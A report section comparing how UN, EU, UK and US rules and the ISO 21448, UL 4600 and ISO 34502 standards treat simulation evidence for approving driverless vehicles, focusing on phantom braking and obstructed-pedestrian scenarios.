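In the European Union, a developer must show a government authority that a driverless vehicle is safe enough before putting it on the road. The authority accepts simulation as part of the evidence, but not all of it. In the United States, no federal body approves a vehicle before it goes on sale, so the developer decides how far to rely on simulation.

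### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated limits. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer's virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria".

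The rules follow a multi-pillar method that combines simulation with track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use. A manufacturer might simulate thousands of pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, stage a few of those scenes on a track to check the simulator, and use road tests to look for situations nobody thought to simulate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must also document a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules rely on this argument instead of a single performance threshold.

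The forum adopted the same requirements in two legal forms. One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to take all or part of it into national law, and gives written reasons if it cannot. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the main difference is that countries that apply No. 185 recognise each other's approvals.

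Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027. January fits No. 185, because members of the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object to a new regulation. On that timetable, No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide, and a revised version is due in September 2026.

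### The European Union

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets detailed rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. An authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, and so far a manufacturer has been able to register only 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical requirements for self-parking vehicles so that the EU can begin to lift this limit, but it leaves the rules on simulation unchanged.

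The 2022 regulation treats "false/missed detection" as a safety hazard even when no part has failed. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with human-driven vehicles doing similar work. The regulation suggests a target of one death in 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the US rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. By their method, demonstrating the target rate would take 100 cars driving day and night for about 34 years without a death.

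Several of the required scenarios involve needless braking or hidden road users:

| Situation | What the vehicle has to do |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian in full view crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |
| The car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle | Avoid a collision |
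| A harmless object, such as a manhole lid or small branch, lies in the lane | Brake no harder than 5 m/s² |
| A hidden road user crosses the path of a self-parking vehicle | Avoid a collision (the vehicle's top speed is 30 km/h) |

For road users who cut into the vehicle's lane, the regulation also sets a limit on what it expects. The vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

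v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing, β the maximum braking rate (usually 6 m/s²), ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 50 km/h, the limit is 1.41 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. This is a simple legal version of a solvable test, since the vehicle is required to avoid only those collisions that it had time to prevent by braking.

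The rule for obstructed pedestrians has no such formula. With the same braking figures, a vehicle at 50 km/h needs a reaction window of about one second to slow by 20 km/h before impact. If the window is shorter, the vehicle has to slow down before the pedestrian appears. The regulation sets no window for this scenario, but cites the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, as possible guidance. It also requires "anticipatory behaviour" around obstructed road users, but gives no number for measuring it.

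The manhole test is the closest the regulation comes to a pass mark for phantoms. It may reveal a phantom if the perception software reports the lid as a stopped car. But it covers only phantoms caused this way, and the braking limit of 5 m/s² is generous. If the vehicle braked at that rate from 50 km/h to a stop, a driver 20 metres behind who took 1.5 seconds to react would have to brake at about 5.2 m/s² to avoid a crash.

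Manufacturers may use simulation to support the safety argument, particularly for scenes that are difficult to stage on a track or on the road. But approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. It must also check how the system responds when a component fails, by feeding in the signals that the faulty component would send. This check is close to error injection, but detectors usually produce phantoms without any fault, and no clause requires a tester to insert a phantom into the object list.

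After launch, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the vehicle performs no worse than the original assessment indicated. The vehicle must record when emergency braking or steering starts and ends, and the reason, place, time and software version. The required data do not include the object list, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether a vehicle braked for a phantom.

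### Britain and the United States

Britain has the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 but does not yet have a working approval system. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes three parts of the regime: technical approval of the vehicle, authorisation for it to drive itself, and regulation once it is in use. Under the Act, the safety principles for authorisation must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

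In June 2026, the government published a draft of these ten principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its consultation closed on 9 September, and the law firm CMS expects the full regime in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Until then, Britain has no settled rule on how much simulation can contribute to an authorisation.

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if a vehicle proves unsafe. In June 2026, the agency proposed removing the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human can drive, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, but testers would use procedures that don't involve a pedal.

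These tests check whether the vehicle can stop when commanded, not whether it brakes at the right moment, so a vehicle that often braked for phantoms could pass them. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles behave in real driving situations.

NHTSA's 2024 emergency-braking standard for ordinary cars is more relevant. In one test, a child runs out from behind parked cars. Two others test for false alarms: in one the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. In both, the system may add no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of braking, half the EU's limit for a manhole lid. As in the EU test, the objects are real but harmless.

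### Judging whether a simulator is credible

A manufacturer that uses simulation results in an EU application must also submit a "simulation handbook" explaining why the authority should trust them. The European Commission sets out what the handbook must cover, including the qualifications of the people who built and ran the simulation. To illustrate the main requirements, suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show how its vehicle responds to phantoms on dry city streets.

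The manufacturer has to state the purpose of the simulation and the conditions in which the results are valid. Here, the purpose would be to measure how the vehicle brakes for a given phantom, not how often phantoms occur. If the manufacturer has checked the simulator only on dry roads at up to 50 km/h, it cannot use the results for wet roads or motorways without further checks.

The manufacturer then has to compare the simulation with physical tests, for example by inserting the same phantom into a real car's object list on a track. The regulation sets no maximum difference between the simulated and physical results. The manufacturer proposes a tolerance and explains why it is small enough for the purpose. The authority may also run its own physical tests.

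The manufacturer also has to quantify uncertainty by finding out which settings affect the result most, estimating how uncertain they are, and calculating how much the result could change. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. In phantom tests, the following driver's reaction time is likely to be one of the most important settings. Under the regulation, manufacturers should also compare different modelling approaches where possible. The learned traffic models SMART and nuPlan-R ranked the same planners differently, which illustrates why one model is not enough.

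Finally, the manufacturer has to keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the application, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. If the simulation includes random events, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly. The junction experiment of Nascimento and colleagues would not meet this requirement because its random seeds were not saved. CARLA's inconsistent repeat runs could also cause difficulties.

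Most published planner tests would also fall short of the requirement to compare simulation with physical tests. nuPlan's scores, for example, come with no measurement of how closely a simulated drive matches the same drive on a track.

### What three standards ask about perception and blocked views

Regulators rely on technical standards for much of the detail. For example, the EU requires its safety assessors to be competent in an early version of ISO 21448.

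ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed. For example, a camera-based detector may have no fault and still classify a shadow as a car. In the standard's terms, the shadow is a triggering condition and the detector's weakness is a performance insufficiency. The developer must look for such combinations, judge how dangerous they are, improve the design or restrict where the vehicle drives, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

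Phantoms and missed detections are performance insufficiencies. A crash with a hidden pedestrian may instead result from what the standard calls an insufficiency of specification. If the specification doesn't require the planner to slow down beside parked vans, the planner can follow it and still hit the pedestrian.

The standard also separates known hazardous situations from unknown ones. Error injection suits the known ones, while new road recordings can reveal unknown ones.

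UL 4600, a US standard for safety cases, lists topics that a safety case has to cover, including false positives and false negatives in perception, but does not prescribe particular tests. An independent assessor checks the argument. For a vehicle that drives in cities, the argument would also have to cover blocked views, because they are a foreseeable hazard there. The developer has to choose measurements that would show after launch if a claim is wrong. To check for needless braking, for example, the developer could count how many times per thousand miles the vehicle stops hard with no object in its path.

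ISO 34502 is the closest of the three to the tests in this report. It divides driving into perception, judgement and control, and builds test scenarios from whatever can disturb each of them. Its perception scenarios include conditions that make sensors miss a hazard or report one that is not there, and places where something blocks the view. A tester can combine these with difficult traffic, such as a car cutting in. Under the standard, the tester then judges whether a competent and careful human driver could have prevented the collision, much as Xiao and colleagues do with their reference driver.

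None of the three standards sets a maximum rate of phantoms or a minimum score in a phantom test. Neither the standards nor the EU regulation names nuPlan, Bench2Drive or any other public research benchmark. A developer could include a benchmark score in a safety case, but would have to explain why the score is relevant to the vehicle and roads in question.

### One safety claim and the evidence it needs

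A developer might claim that its vehicle does not brake dangerously for phantoms on city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h. Nobody can test that claim until the developer defines "dangerously".

One way to limit how hard a vehicle brakes for a phantom is to borrow a figure from the EU rule on pulling out in front of traffic that has right of way. Under that rule, an approaching driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must not need to brake harder than 3 m/s². If the same limit applies to a driver 20 metres behind at 50 km/h, the vehicle can brake to a stop at no more than about 2.9 m/s².

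| Question | Evidence | Can simulation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often do phantoms occur on these streets, and how long do they last? | Detector output from road drives, compared with what was really there | No |
| How does the planner respond to them? | Closed-loop runs with injected phantoms | Yes |
| Can the driver behind cope? | The same runs with different gaps and reaction times | Yes, if the gaps and reaction times come from real traffic |
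| Does the real vehicle brake like the simulated one? | Phantoms inserted into a real vehicle's object list on a track | No |
| Does the defence against phantoms make the vehicle ignore real objects? | Paired runs with real hazards, plus physical tests | Mostly |
| Are there kinds of phantom that nobody expected? | New road recordings | Only in part, using realistic images |
| Does the claim still hold after launch? | Records of hard braking and rear-end collisions | No |

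The fifth question is there because of cases like Ford's BlueCruise, where a rule meant to prevent false detections also made the car ignore stationary vehicles.

Simulation can be used to answer only some of these questions, but it can greatly reduce the driving needed to answer the others. Suppose the developer accepts one dangerous phantom stop per million miles, and 2% of the phantoms that get past the vehicle's filter cause such a stop in simulation. The developer then has to show that these phantoms occur no more than once in 20,000 miles, which takes 60,000 miles of recordings without such a phantom for 95% confidence. Without simulation, the developer would need three million miles of driving without a dangerous phantom stop.

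The saving in recorded miles depends on 2% of phantoms being dangerous. If real phantoms last longer than the injected ones, and 10% of them are dangerous, the limit falls to one phantom per 100,000 miles, and the developer needs 300,000 miles of recordings instead of 60,000. The track tests cannot reveal this mistake because they use the same injected phantoms, so the developer has to compare the simulated phantoms with those in the detector's logs.

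### How much weight simulation should carry

The case for making simulation the main evidence is that some tests require too many runs or are too dangerous to do with real cars. Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate that measuring a very low failure rate precisely takes billions of random runs, more than anyone could stage on a track. Testers also can't safely make a car brake for nothing again and again in front of real drivers.

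Some regulators and carmakers also want simulation to replace certain physical tests. At a recent UN workshop, the UK and the European Commission proposed virtual testing as an optional alternative to physical tests in vehicle regulations generally, and OICA, the international association of carmakers, presented its own approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open issues include how to grade a simulator's credibility, how to set safety margins and what qualifications the authorities need.

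The Commission's rules for driverless vehicles give simulation a supporting role. Manufacturers must show that simulated results match physical ones, so some physical testing is unavoidable. Sorokin and colleagues found that results differed between simulators, which supports this caution.

Replacing physical tests of stopping distance with simulation is fairly easy to justify, because brakes and tyres follow well-understood physics and a few track runs can confirm the model. A phantom test also depends on how the driver behind reacts and how long real phantoms last, and track runs cannot confirm either. Simulation can still be the main evidence for how the planner responds to a given phantom, because no other method can safely cover so many cases. An authority that accepts simulation for that purpose should also ask for the detector's road logs.
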